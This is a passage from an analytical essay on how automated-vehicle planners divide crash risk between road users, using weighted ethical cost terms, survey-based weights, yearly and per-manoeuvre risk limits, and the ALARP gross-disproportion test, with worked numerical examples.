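| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combination, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combination more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, while harm to the car's occupants rose by about 6%. It transferred risk to other motorists as well as to the car's own passengers. Subtracting the vulnerable road users from the third parties leaves mainly people in other vehicles, and harm to this group rose by about a third, from 3.16 to 4.23.

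The table also suggests that the fairness terms made little difference at these weights. A planner that minimised only total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the combination did, and it caused less harm overall. Most of the improvement came from counting other people's risk at all. Minimising inequality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but compared with minimising total risk, it reduced their harm by only 0.69 units while increasing the occupants' harm by 5.42.

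These results show how the weights affect the division of harm, but they can't be used to predict casualties on real roads. The simulated road users followed fixed tracks and did not react, so a vehicle behind might drive into the car because it had slowed down. The tests left out the responsibility term for the same reason, so they don't show its effect. The scenarios were also unusually hard. In a 2023 competition using scenarios from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the other. With few crashes to compare, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

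### Who chooses the weights

The weights can decide who faces the danger in an emergency. In the street scene discussed earlier, braking gave the pedestrian a 20% chance of dying and the passenger 1%, while swerving gave each of them 12%. Take these as the planner's risk figures, and assume that the worst possible harm is the same either way and that nobody is at fault. The costs are

braking: 0.105·w_B + 0.19·w_E

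swerving: 0.12·w_B

The car swerves if the equality weight is more than about 8% of the weight on total risk, so it swerves when the two weights are equal and brakes when the equality weight is zero. Comfort and journey time do not affect the choice, because the planner does not use them when no permitted path remains.

Accounting for responsibility can reverse the car's decision. With the survey weights, the car would swerve. If the software assigned the pedestrian a responsibility of 0.8 for stepping out, the car would brake instead, raising the pedestrian's chance of dying from 12% to 20%.

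Geisslinger and colleagues did not claim to know the right weights. They wanted road users to settle them by social consensus, and accepted that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. If individuals chose, an owner could become safer in cases like this one by lowering the equality weight, even though no term in the formula favours the car's occupants. The owner could gain much of the benefit of a car that puts its occupants first while using a formula that appears to treat everyone alike.

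Geisslinger tried to measure public opinion with an online survey. Each participant answered nine questions, choosing each time between two ways of distributing probability and harm across two unnamed people. Removing people who had clicked through too quickly left 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality.

These averages are weak evidence of what society wants. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were young and German. Their answers also varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus. The questions used large probabilities, such as 20% or 80%, while the car's average risk in the simulations was about 3 in 100,000. People may well think differently about fairness when both risks are tiny.

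Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested a situation closer to ordinary driving. They showed people in Germany a picture of an automated car travelling between two other road users and let them move it left or right in 99 small steps. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist, and told some participants to imagine themselves inside the automated car.

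On average, participants put the automated car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, they left the fuller vehicle roughly nine steps more room than when the numbers were equal. So they accepted more collisions to make the deadliest ones less likely. Participants who imagined themselves in the automated car made much the same choice as the others, even though moving away from the middle increased their own imagined risk.

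Cyclists got a little extra room. This preference could have been due to chance when the car on the other side held one person, but it was clearer when the car held four or five. The cyclist's physical vulnerability does not explain the preference, because every collision in the experiment was fatal. Krügel and Uhl suggest that it might be justified because cyclists pose less danger to other people.

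The researchers kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly, so the final group may not represent the German public well. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result, though. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 51 participants to find the position with the lowest chance of a crash, and the participants chose the middle on average.

The Munich planner could not apply the participants' main preference, because it assigns one risk figure to each road user it detects and, as Geisslinger notes, has no information about how many people are inside another vehicle. It would count a full minibus and a car with only a driver once each, though their risk figures could differ because of their size and speed.

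### Criticism of the planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the design in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) cite Kirchmair and Paulo for the complaint that the design does not make clear how its makers selected the principles, how it resolves conflicts between them, or how the results fit legal and social expectations.

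No formal reply seems to have appeared, but Geisslinger's dissertation answers part of this criticism. Geisslinger treats conflict between the principles as the reason for combining them, compares them with several that the planner leaves out, and concedes that the selection may be incomplete. This is a fair defence of using more than one principle. It does not justify any particular way of resolving conflicts between them, because the weights in the sum determine how conflicts are resolved, and those weights come from a small survey.

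The complaint about context is strongest for the worst-harm term. This term draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should arrange its basic institutions to benefit its worst-off members, but he was not writing about single events that last two seconds. The planner also identifies the greatest possible injury, which someone with a low overall risk may face, so it may not help the person most at risk.

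*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which Kirchmair co-wrote, notes that many people faced with a choice between two victims would rather treat them "equally", and argues that this can mean different things. It could mean giving everyone the same risk (as in the planner's equality term), giving everyone's risk the same weight (as in its total-risk term), or choosing at random. Geisslinger rejected random choice because a manufacturer would find it hard to justify taking a path that its own software rated worse.

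Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on how to regulate such dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes their view that "we the people have to decide" whom to save. Geisslinger and colleagues also wanted the public to choose. But engineers would still have to turn the public's decision into weights, and a vote for "fairness" would be too vague for that.

### Collective risk

More recent work considers whose estimate of risk a planner should use. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* calculates two risks for each pair of vehicles, one based on the automated car's own information and one based on its estimate of what the other road user can predict. The two can differ when, for example, an automated car overtakes a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The automated car may have tracked the slower car throughout and rated the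 manoeuvre as safe, while the other driver is taken by surprise.

In 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a motorway, an egoistic planner minimised only the automated car's risk, an altruistic one minimised only other people's, and a collective one averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

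The collective planner was not always more cautious. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged behind them when they were less certain.

The paper criticises the Munich planner for using only the automated car's perspective and ignoring differences in uncertainty and severity. The criticism about uncertainty is correct, because the planner uses the same collision probability for both parties. But its harm model does account for severity, estimating very different harms for a pedestrian and a passenger from the same impact.

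It is also debatable whether another driver's uncertainty belongs in a measure of risk, since surprise alone does not injure anyone. The best reason to include it is that a surprised driver may brake or swerve dangerously. The simulations could not test this, because the other vehicles did not react to the automated car. The researchers also set the level of uncertainty by hand, so the reported reductions depend partly on their assumptions. The scenarios were set at junctions, merges and a motorway, so the study provides little evidence about pedestrians.

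### Human reasons

Suryana and colleagues take a broader approach, scoring paths by how well they match different people's reasons. In their example, a car follows a cyclist at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal, with no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car close behind for long. The software scores each path for each person, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up.

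With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind the cyclist ranked last. Small changes in the weights sometimes abruptly changed which option ranked first. Greater weight on the cyclist favoured overtaking with a wide gap, while greater weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind.

The method also multiplies the total by a balance factor that falls as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if one person gets no weight. Suryana and colleagues intend this to prevent designers from ignoring anyone. But for a given set of weights, the factor is the same for every path, so it can't change which path ranks first. A factor of zero would reveal that a designer had ignored the cyclist, but the factor wouldn't correct a weight that was merely low.

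Equal weights can mislead by seeming neutral. In the close pass, they make a driver's delay count as much as a cyclist's safety and comfort, whereas the gross-disproportion test would favour the cyclist's safety. The scores are also based on distance and time rather than the probability of a collision or injury, so they don't measure the cyclist's risk.

### When the software produces no risk figures

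All these methods calculate separate figures for the people affected, but an end-to-end model need not. Such a model is a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or a steering command, for example by imitating recorded human driving. The way it drives still divides risk between road users. If the drivers in the recordings left cyclists too little room, the model will probably do the same.

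But the model contains no equality weight for an engineer to find or change. To give cyclists more room, the manufacturer has to alter the training and then check whether anything else changed, such as the car's distance from oncoming traffic. Geisslinger concludes that requiring manufacturers to disclose how their software makes decisions would work only if people can interpret the software, which rules out black-box networks.

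A separate program could instead calculate risk outside the model. Suryana and colleagues say that their scoring method could be added to an end-to-end planner without major changes to the car's controls. The program can choose between paths if the model proposes several, but can only grade the path if there is just one. The Munich formulas for collision probability and harm could be used in the same way. But the figures would be the separate program's estimates, with its own errors, and would not show why the model had proposed the path.

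The other option is to test the model's behaviour. Geisslinger suggests using scenarios in which the ethical principles, including selfishness, lead to different paths. In most of the simulated scenarios the paths were similar, but in some the preferred positions after two seconds were more than 10 metres apart on average. Ordinary scenarios would reveal much less, because Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners' paths were hard to tell apart in any single case, even though the harm they caused differed over 2,000 cases.

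A regulator could interpret such tests in the same way as the answers to Geisslinger's survey. Each answer ruled out some combinations of weights, so nine answers narrowed the range. If the car swerved in the street scene, it would be behaving as if its equality weight were more than about 8% of its weight on total risk. Other scenarios could narrow the range further.

The formula matched all nine answers for 81% of survey respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers. A trained model's decisions might not match any set of weights. The model could protect pedestrians well in daylight and badly at dusk because its training data included few pedestrians at dusk. Its manufacturer could report how the car divided risk in the tests, but could not accurately give a single rule for how it would do so on the road.

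## Turning a yearly risk limit into a limit on one manoeuvre

A regulator could cap the risk of any single manoeuvre and leave the rest to the manufacturer, which would avoid the need to choose weights or interpret a trained model. But HSE's limits apply to one person's chance of being killed in a year, while a car chooses its path for the next few seconds, so someone would have to convert the yearly limit into a limit per manoeuvre. Engineers have tried both putting a limit into the planning software and dividing up a limit for society as a whole.

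### The limit in the Munich planner

Maximum acceptable risk is a limit in the planning software above which the car rejects a manoeuvre if a permitted one exists. The Munich planner uses this limit, along with its checks for physical feasibility and predicted collisions, to sort possible paths into four validity levels. It must then choose from the highest level that contains any path at all. Geisslinger writes the part of the rule that deals with risk as

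U_V = all paths u with R(u) ≤ R_max, if there are any

U_V = all paths, if there are none

where U_V is the set the planner may choose from, R(u) the risk of path u and R_max the maximum acceptable risk.

Geisslinger shows the effect with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a risk limit, the car overtook because its cost function weighed risk against delay and the scooter was very slow. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, a value chosen only for illustration, the planner rejected every overtaking path and the car stayed behind, even though it had no specific rule about overtaking scooters. The planner had to look two seconds ahead because one second was too short to assess the danger.

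In ordinary driving, such a limit rules out some risks regardless of how much time they would save. Weights alone cannot do this, because a weighted sum will accept almost any risk if the saving in time is large enough. HSE combines a limit with a cost comparison for much the same reason.

In an emergency the second line of the rule applies, and every path becomes available again. Geisslinger and colleagues then have the planner minimise only its risk cost. In the street scene, braking gives the pedestrian a 20% chance of dying and swerving gives 12%. Braking exceeds a limit of 1 in 10 million by a factor of 2 million and swerving by a factor of 1.2 million, so both fail, and both would still fail if the limit were a thousand times higher. The weights alone therefore determine what the car does.

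Geisslinger reran the 2,000 simulated scenarios with different limits. In the table, average risk is the chance of serious injury per 100,000, and total harm is the sum of the harm values from all crashes.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk, standard planner | Average risk, ethical planner | Total harm, ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
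| 1 in 10,000 | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 1 in a million | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

Setting a risk limit helped, but the strictest limit did slightly worse than the next strictest. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which other road users do not react when the car slows down or stops. The average speed rose slightly as the limit tightened, from 8.68 to 8.75 metres per second. The split of harm between the car's occupants, other motorists and vulnerable road users hardly changed. With the standard planner and a limit of 1 in 100,000, the risk exceeded the limit in about 3% of planning steps, although the scenarios were unusually dangerous.

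None of this shows what the limit should be. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), a follow-up by the Munich group, looks for a value through risk-benefit analysis, the method regulators use to approve medicines. The benefit here is mobility. The researchers compare automated vehicles with other ways of travelling, whose risks people already accept, and consider ethical and psychological effects on acceptance. They describe this as a first attempt to quantify an accepted risk. Their 2,000 simulations confirmed that lower limits can reduce risk.

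The comparison with medicines fits passengers better than pedestrians. A patient takes the drug and gets the benefit, but a pedestrian may be injured by a car that was taking someone else to work.

A limit on each manoeuvre also doesn't determine the yearly risk unless we know how often the car comes close to it. If the limit is a 1 in 10 million chance of serious injury on each two-second path, a car that always drove at the limit would follow 1,800 such paths an hour and seriously injure someone about every 5,600 hours. A car that obeyed the same limit but came near it only once an hour, and otherwise drove with almost no risk, would seriously injure someone about once in 10 million hours.

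### Accident rates for a whole fleet

Other engineers start from the yearly figure. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, derived limits for automated cars on German motorways. They considered ALARP, but found that the railway standard they used gave no values for the boundaries of its risk regions. They instead set separate requirements for the cars' users, other people on the road ("passers-by") and society.

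Users get the loosest limit, because they choose the technology and benefit from it. Junietz and colleagues start with the existing death rate on German motorways and add a small allowance for new risk. The allowance comes from a rule in the railway standard that one technical system may add no more than a twentieth of the death rate of ten-year-olds, which is the lowest of any age. That is about 2.5 deaths per million people a year. For someone who drives 4,000 km a year on motorways, the existing rate and the allowance together come to 2.15 deaths per billion km.

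For passers-by, the new risk must stay below one death per 4 million people a year. This is a quarter of the level that studies from the 1970s and 1980s found people would accept for involuntary risks, since life has become safer in the meantime. Converted to distance, the limit is

deaths per km ≤ 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ / µ

where µ is the share of vehicles that are automated. If the share is 10%, automated cars may kill one passer-by every 1.6 billion km. If it rises to 50%, they may do so only once every 8 billion km, because each passer-by now meets five times as many of them. The passers-by requirement becomes stricter than the users' once Germany has about 1.6 million automated cars.

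Society's requirement depends on the total number of fatal accidents. Motorway deaths have been falling, and the yearly number of fatal accidents varies randomly around the trend by about 23. Junietz and colleagues would let automated cars add about 23 fatal accidents a year at first, so that manufacturers can learn from experience, but would require about 69 fewer than the trend predicts once the cars reach full market share.

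Separating users from passers-by is better than using a single total, because it stops a manufacturer from offsetting danger to other people with its customers' safety. But the passers-by figure is rather harsh, because it includes the new risk that automated cars bring and leaves out the risk from the human drivers they replace. The study's reason is that people will not give automated cars credit for replacing human drivers until the accident statistics are beyond dispute. Pedestrians are not allowed on motorways, so the passers-by in this study are mostly people in other vehicles.

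Junietz and colleagues explain that these limits apply to rates of death, not to behaviour in particular situations, and that nobody can derive requirements for an individual vehicle directly from the limits. Official rules have a similar gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's example of an acceptance criterion is net accident statistics, and that it remains unclear how a manufacturer should deal with anything those statistics leave out.

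### A budget for each class of harm

A quantitative risk norm divides the limit more finely. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a replacement for the car industry's usual method, in which engineers list every hazard and every situation where it might matter. An automated vehicle can meet an almost endless number of situations, and its own decisions affect how often it meets them. For example, a car that slows down beside parked vans will rarely need to brake hard.

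The norm has several classes of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. Engineers then sort every possible incident into types and give each type a share of the budget. For every class of consequence,

the sum of the frequencies from all incident types < the accepted frequency for that class

In one of their illustrations, a collision with a vulnerable road user at under 10 km/h causes a light injury in 70% of cases and a moderate one in 30%. Suppose the norm allows ten moderate injuries per billion km. A manufacturer that plans for 20 such collisions over that distance uses up six of the ten, leaving four for every other type of incident. If the total across all types exceeds ten, the manufacturer has to make some type of incident rarer. The norm can also include near misses, such as driving within a metre of a pedestrian at more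 than 10 km/h.

BMW has already used a related method commercially, for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers divided an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into budgets for each hazard scenario, then estimated the residual risk by simulation.

A budget for deaths doesn't determine who dies. If a car's sensors detect children less reliably than adults, a manufacturer could in principle meet the budget even if every person killed was a child. Warg and colleagues warn that this would hardly be acceptable. The remedy is a separate budget for children or pedestrians, but the norm doesn't require one, and someone would have to decide how large it should be.

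The proposal also does not cover the hardest case. Warg and colleagues consider an emergency brake that detects a pedestrian in front of the car while a heavy truck follows close behind. They see no obvious way to specify a brake that avoids both collisions. They argue that an automated vehicle is different because its task is to drive safely from A to B, which is safe by definition. This is true of the specification, and a good driving policy would often leave more room in front of the truck. But if the car still ends up between the pedestrian and the truck, it has the same problem as the emergency brake.

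### From a year to a single encounter

An invented example shows how far a yearly limit can reach. Suppose a regulator decides that automated vehicles may expose a pedestrian to a 1 in a million chance of death each year. This is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. The pedestrian meets 2,000 automated vehicles a year. Dividing the limit equally between these encounters gives

0.000001 / 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

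or 1 in 2 billion for each encounter.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, and the best manoeuvre still leaves a 10% chance of death. That is 200 million times the limit for an encounter. If the limit applied to each manoeuvre, every option would exceed it, including taking no action.

The comparison is a mistake, however, because the limit for an encounter is an average over all encounters, and in nearly all of them the pedestrian is in no danger. The 10% applies only once the emergency has begun. Similarly, an aircraft design target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours doesn't help a pilot decide what to do after such a failure has happened.

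To use the limit properly, the regulator has to include how often emergencies arise:

q × d ≤ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where q is the chance that an encounter turns into an emergency and d is the pedestrian's average chance of dying in one. If d is 10% and all the risk comes from such emergencies, q can be at most 1 in 200 million. Among 100,000 pedestrians like this one, there could be one emergency a year and one death every ten years. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same step in the terms of ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle. Engineers turn an accepted rate of harm into an accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour that leads to it.

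A manufacturer can learn a good deal about design from this. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example of a car with three sensors that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If they fail independently, the car will fail to brake in time about once in 91,000 encounters. If every such failure led to an emergency with a 10% chance of death, the car would meet the limit only if fewer than one encounter in about 2,200 required it to stop. Otherwise it might need better sensors, or a driving policy that avoids situations where it has to stop suddenly. Assuming independence is optimistic, since heavy rain can impair several sensors at once.

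Real vehicles face many kinds of danger, so *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) estimates a vehicle's residual risk by multiplying the frequency of each kind of scenario by its expected harm and adding up the results. This works well for common events, whose frequency can be counted. The paper's data, from more than 110,000 km of motorway driving in Europe, contained 6,316 cases of another vehicle cutting in, or about one every 17 km. An emergency that should happen once in 200 million encounters is too rare to count this way, so its frequency has to come from models.

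The limit for an encounter also depends on how many automated vehicles the regulator assumes a person meets in a year. A school crossing attendant who meets 20,000 a year would need a limit ten times stricter than the original pedestrian's, and that pedestrian would need the same stricter limit if the fleet grew tenfold. A limit calculated for the average pedestrian would therefore expose the people who meet the most vehicles to more than the yearly risk limit.

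A yearly limit can influence what happens in an emergency, but only indirectly. In the street scene, d is 20% if the car always brakes and 12% if it always swerves. Always braking meets the limit if emergencies occur less than once in 400 million encounters, and always swerving meets it if they occur less than once in 240 million. If emergencies occur once in 300 million encounters, the limit rules out always braking. The manufacturer could then make the car swerve, or slow it down near parked vans until emergencies became rarer than one in 400 million, when the limit would permit either manoeuvre. The passenger also has a yearly limit, and swerving uses it up twelve times as fast as braking.

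The yearly limit therefore restricts how often emergencies arise and how deadly they are on average. Once a driving policy meets that limit, the limit gives no reason to prefer one manoeuvre to another in an emergency.

### A separate limit for emergencies

Setting a second, much higher limit for emergencies would not solve the problem, because no single number would work in every emergency. Suppose no manoeuvre may give anyone more than a 15% chance of dying. In the street scene, this limit would allow swerving (12% for each person) and rule out braking (20% for the pedestrian). But a 25% limit would allow both, and a 10% limit would rule out both. Only a limit between 12% and 20% would leave exactly one option.

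Even where a limit determines which manoeuvre the car must take, the result may be worse. Suppose one manoeuvre gives one person a 16% chance of dying, and another gives each of five people a 14% chance. With a limit of 15% on each person's risk, the car must take the second, which raises the expected number of deaths from 0.16 to 0.70. The regulator could add a limit on expected deaths, but then some manoeuvres would meet one limit and exceed the other.

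It is hard to see what an emergency limit could be based on. HSE based its yearly limits on risks that people tolerate in return for some benefit, and the Munich group similarly compares forms of travel. Nobody tolerates a 15% chance of death for a car journey, so there is no accepted practice to copy. The limit would have to be based on a view about fairness, such as how much danger one person should bear to protect another.

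Developers already choose thresholds for their own software. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a car that normally follows a neural network but switches to a second planner, based on mathematical optimisation, when the highest risk along the path passes a certain value. Its developers found that value by experiment. Letting developers choose a threshold this way is reasonable for deciding when to stop relying on the neural network, but it would be a poor way to decide how much risk of death a car may impose on a pedestrian, because the manufacturer has an incentive to favour its customers inside the car.

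A public authority would have more right to choose. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities already set risk limits implicitly, for example through speed limits, and they want society to debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. Warg and colleagues expect the upper limit to be partly political but don't say who should set it, and they admit that stating how many people a vehicle may kill could seem controversial. In Britain, the transport secretary would be the natural choice. But the Department for Transport has declined to set a numerical limit even for whole fleets, and it would have far less data on emergencies.

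Whoever set the limit would also have to specify which measure of risk it applies to. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares possible paths using four measures of risk, including the expected harm and the worst case. It concludes that no path is best under all four, and that the preferred path depends on both the measure and the level of risk considered acceptable. Two manufacturers could therefore apply the same numerical limit but choose different paths because they measure risk differently.

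Some engineers would rather make dangerous events so rare that the question hardly arises. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a safety conference, describes a proposal for driver-assistance systems that would make a critical event so unlikely that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. This is a sensible aim for system faults, but it is much stricter than the yearly limit in the example. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for 1,000 hours and meeting 50 pedestrians an hour, would have 5 billion encounters. At one emergency per 200 million encounters, the fleet would have 25 emergencies. A manufacturer also can't prevent pedestrians from stepping out from behind vans.

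In some of those emergencies no manoeuvre will meet the limit, and the car will need another rule. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which Op den Camp and colleagues quote, requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another. When no safe way out exists, the car could either take the manoeuvre that comes closest to the limit, which in the street scene means swerving, or minimise the total risk, which means braking. Switching to a second planner would not help, because that planner would need a rule too.

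A fixed default, such as always braking in the lane, would be easier to test and easier for others to predict, because drivers expect a car in trouble to brake. Swerving may also endanger someone who was not involved. But in the street scene, this default leaves the pedestrian with a 20% chance of dying to spare the passenger an extra 11 percentage points of risk, and neither the yearly limit nor the emergency limit can justify that trade-off.

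## Applying the test when protecting one person endangers another

Suppose the car in the opening example has only two options. Option A is to brake in its lane, which gives the pedestrian a 0.30 chance of dying and the occupant a 0.01 chance. Option B is to brake and swerve into the barrier, which gives the pedestrian a 0.05 chance and the occupant a 0.15 chance. These figures are invented. Assume also that neither person is at fault and that both options cost the manufacturer the same.

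The sacrifice that Edwards weighed against a risk was money, time or trouble, but here it is another person's safety. The simplest way to adapt the test is to put the occupant's extra danger where the cost would normally go. Moving from A to B adds 0.14 expected deaths inside the car and prevents 0.25 outside it:

0.14 / 0.25 = 0.56

This is well below a disproportion factor of 3, so the test requires the car to swerve.

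But the duty protects the occupant too. Starting from B, braking in the lane would prevent 0.14 expected deaths and add 0.25:

0.25 / 0.14 = 1.79

This ratio is also below 3, so the test again requires the car to brake in its lane. Putting a money value on the deaths does not change the ratio, because the same value appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

### Why the test requires both moves

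The numbers in this example are not unusual. Let r be the danger added to one person divided by the danger removed from the other, and let k be the disproportion factor. The test requires the move if r ≤ k. Reversing the move swaps the gain and the loss, so the ratio becomes 1/r, and the test requires the reverse move if 1/r ≤ k. Both conditions hold whenever

1/k ≤ r ≤ k

With a factor of 3, the test requires two incompatible manoeuvres whenever the ratio of one person's gain to the other's loss is between 1/3 and 3. It gives a single answer only if one person gains more than three times what the other loses. In the street scene from earlier sections, swerving lowers the pedestrian's risk by 8 percentage points and raises the passenger's by 11. The ratio is about 1.4, so the test requires both manoeuvres there too.

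With a factor of 1, the contradiction would arise only when the two risks are equal, but the test would then be ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 10, which HSE has suggested for high risks to the public, it arises whenever the ratio of the two risks is between 0.1 and 10. HSE raises the factor as the danger grows, which widens this range and makes the test less useful as death becomes more likely.

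The factor gives the test what HSE calls "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety". When the choice is between a pedestrian and an occupant, each manoeuvre protects one and endangers the other, so a bias towards safety doesn't favour either manoeuvre.

An inspector following HSE's procedure could run into the contradiction. In its note on major hazards, HSE tells inspectors to consider the risks to workers and to other people separately, and expects both to be ALARP. Suppose the occupant is a company employee monitoring a trial. If the car brakes, the company could have done more for the pedestrian, and if it swerves, the company could have done more for its employee. The note also requires a duty-holder to adopt every reasonably practicable measure. That makes sense for measures that work together, such as a guard and an alarm, but a car can't carry out two manoeuvres at once.

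One could reply that danger to a person was never a "sacrifice" in the sense of Edwards, which concerned what the mine's owner would have to give up. This reading of the case is fair and removes the contradiction, but the test will then ignore the occupant's danger unless it is included elsewhere in the calculation.

### Offsetting the added risk

HSE's answer is to subtract the added danger from the benefit. If a measure transfers risk to other people, the note on major hazards says, that risk "should be offset against the benefits the measures provide". The ratio becomes

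cost / (danger removed − danger added)

with the dangers converted into money. Moving from A to B removes 0.25 expected deaths and adds 0.14, so the net benefit is 0.11, and there is no money cost to set against it. The test requires the car to swerve. Moving back has a net benefit of −0.11, which means it is not a safety measure at all. Offsetting therefore selects B, with 0.20 expected deaths in total, over A, with 0.31.

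HSE also reasons this way when it regulates. For example, ventilation that extracts a harmful substance from a workplace may increase the risk to the surrounding community, so HSE would examine the trade-off before requiring the ventilation.

Offsetting removes the contradiction, but it also removes the gross-disproportion test, because disproportion factors of 2, 3 and 10 all give the same answer when the money cost is zero. The only rule left is to choose the manoeuvre with the fewest expected deaths, and that rule doesn't depend on ALARP.

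The disproportion factor matters again if the manoeuvres also differ in cost, and the results can be unattractive. Suppose swerving would do £20,000 more damage to the car and reduce total expected deaths by 0.002. At £2.5 million per death prevented, the benefit is £5,000, so the cost is four times the benefit. With a factor of 3, the manufacturer could program the car not to swerve, to save on repairs. The German ethics commission's rule that human life comes before property would forbid this.

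In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen offers a principle that supports the German rule. In his example, a driver must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of causing a rockslide that would destroy a thousand parked cars but hurt nobody. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rockslide, because the car owners' claims are too weak to compete with the cyclist's, however many owners there are. The principle is harder to apply to very small risks, since every safety budget trades some chance of death against money, but it seems right for an emergency in which someone is already in serious danger.

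HSE limits offsetting to risks that the duty-holder controls. An earlier version of the note, also withdrawn, gave the example of a company that stops storing a hazardous substance on its site and has road tankers deliver it as needed, which puts people along the route at risk. HSE said that the company must consider this added risk, but only as far as it has control over it. The limit makes little difference to the choice between A and B, because the car's software controls the danger to both. It might matter for a driver who is following too closely and could hit the car from behind, but the manufacturer could hardly leave out the risk to that driver, because it decides how sharply its car brakes.

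The status of the offsetting rule is uncertain. HSE has withdrawn the note, and the rule comes from 2001 guidelines for inspectors that HSE was reviewing in June 2025. ORR also doubts that a company may offset risks from separate hazards. But both dangers in the example come from the same car in the same second, so offsetting would probably be acceptable even under ORR's narrower view.

Offsetting requires accurate estimates, which is a practical weakness. If the occupant's chance of dying in the swerve were above 0.26 instead of 0.15, B would have the higher total. HSE warned inspectors that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that a cost-benefit ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from 1. Swerving removes only 1.79 times as much danger as it adds, so by that standard the two amounts may not differ significantly.

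### Two options with the same total

Now add option C, in which the car brakes and steers only part of the way towards the barrier.

| Option | Pedestrian's chance of death | Occupant's chance of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in the lane | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| B: brake and swerve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C: brake and steer part of the way | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Offsetting rules out A but doesn't distinguish between B and C. Moving from C to B lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.11 and raises the occupant's by the same amount, so the net benefit is zero. But the occupant bears three quarters of the remaining risk in B, while the pedestrian bears four fifths of it in C.

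Without offsetting, the third option turns the contradiction into a loop. With a factor of 3, the test requires the car to move from C to B (a ratio of 1), from B to A (1.79) and from A back to C (0.21), so a manufacturer that followed it could not settle on any of the three options.

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that when only the total counts, a big enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. Counting only the total also ignores the difference between exposing yourself to a danger and exposing someone else to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between giving one person a 0.9 chance of death and giving each of a hundred people a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so a rule that minimises the total would put the risk on the one person, though many people would rather spread it out.

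A good reply is that spreading the risk adds 0.1 expected deaths. But that reply doesn't apply to the choice between B and C, where choosing the fairer option adds none. The equality term in the Munich planner would slightly favor B, where the two risks differ by 0.10 instead of 0.12, but that preference does not come from ALARP.

### Treating the occupant's danger as a cost

The factor could affect the result again if the test protected only people outside the car. The occupant's danger would then count only as a sacrifice, much like the mine owner's money. The test would require the moves from A to B and from C to B but never the reverse, so the car would swerve.

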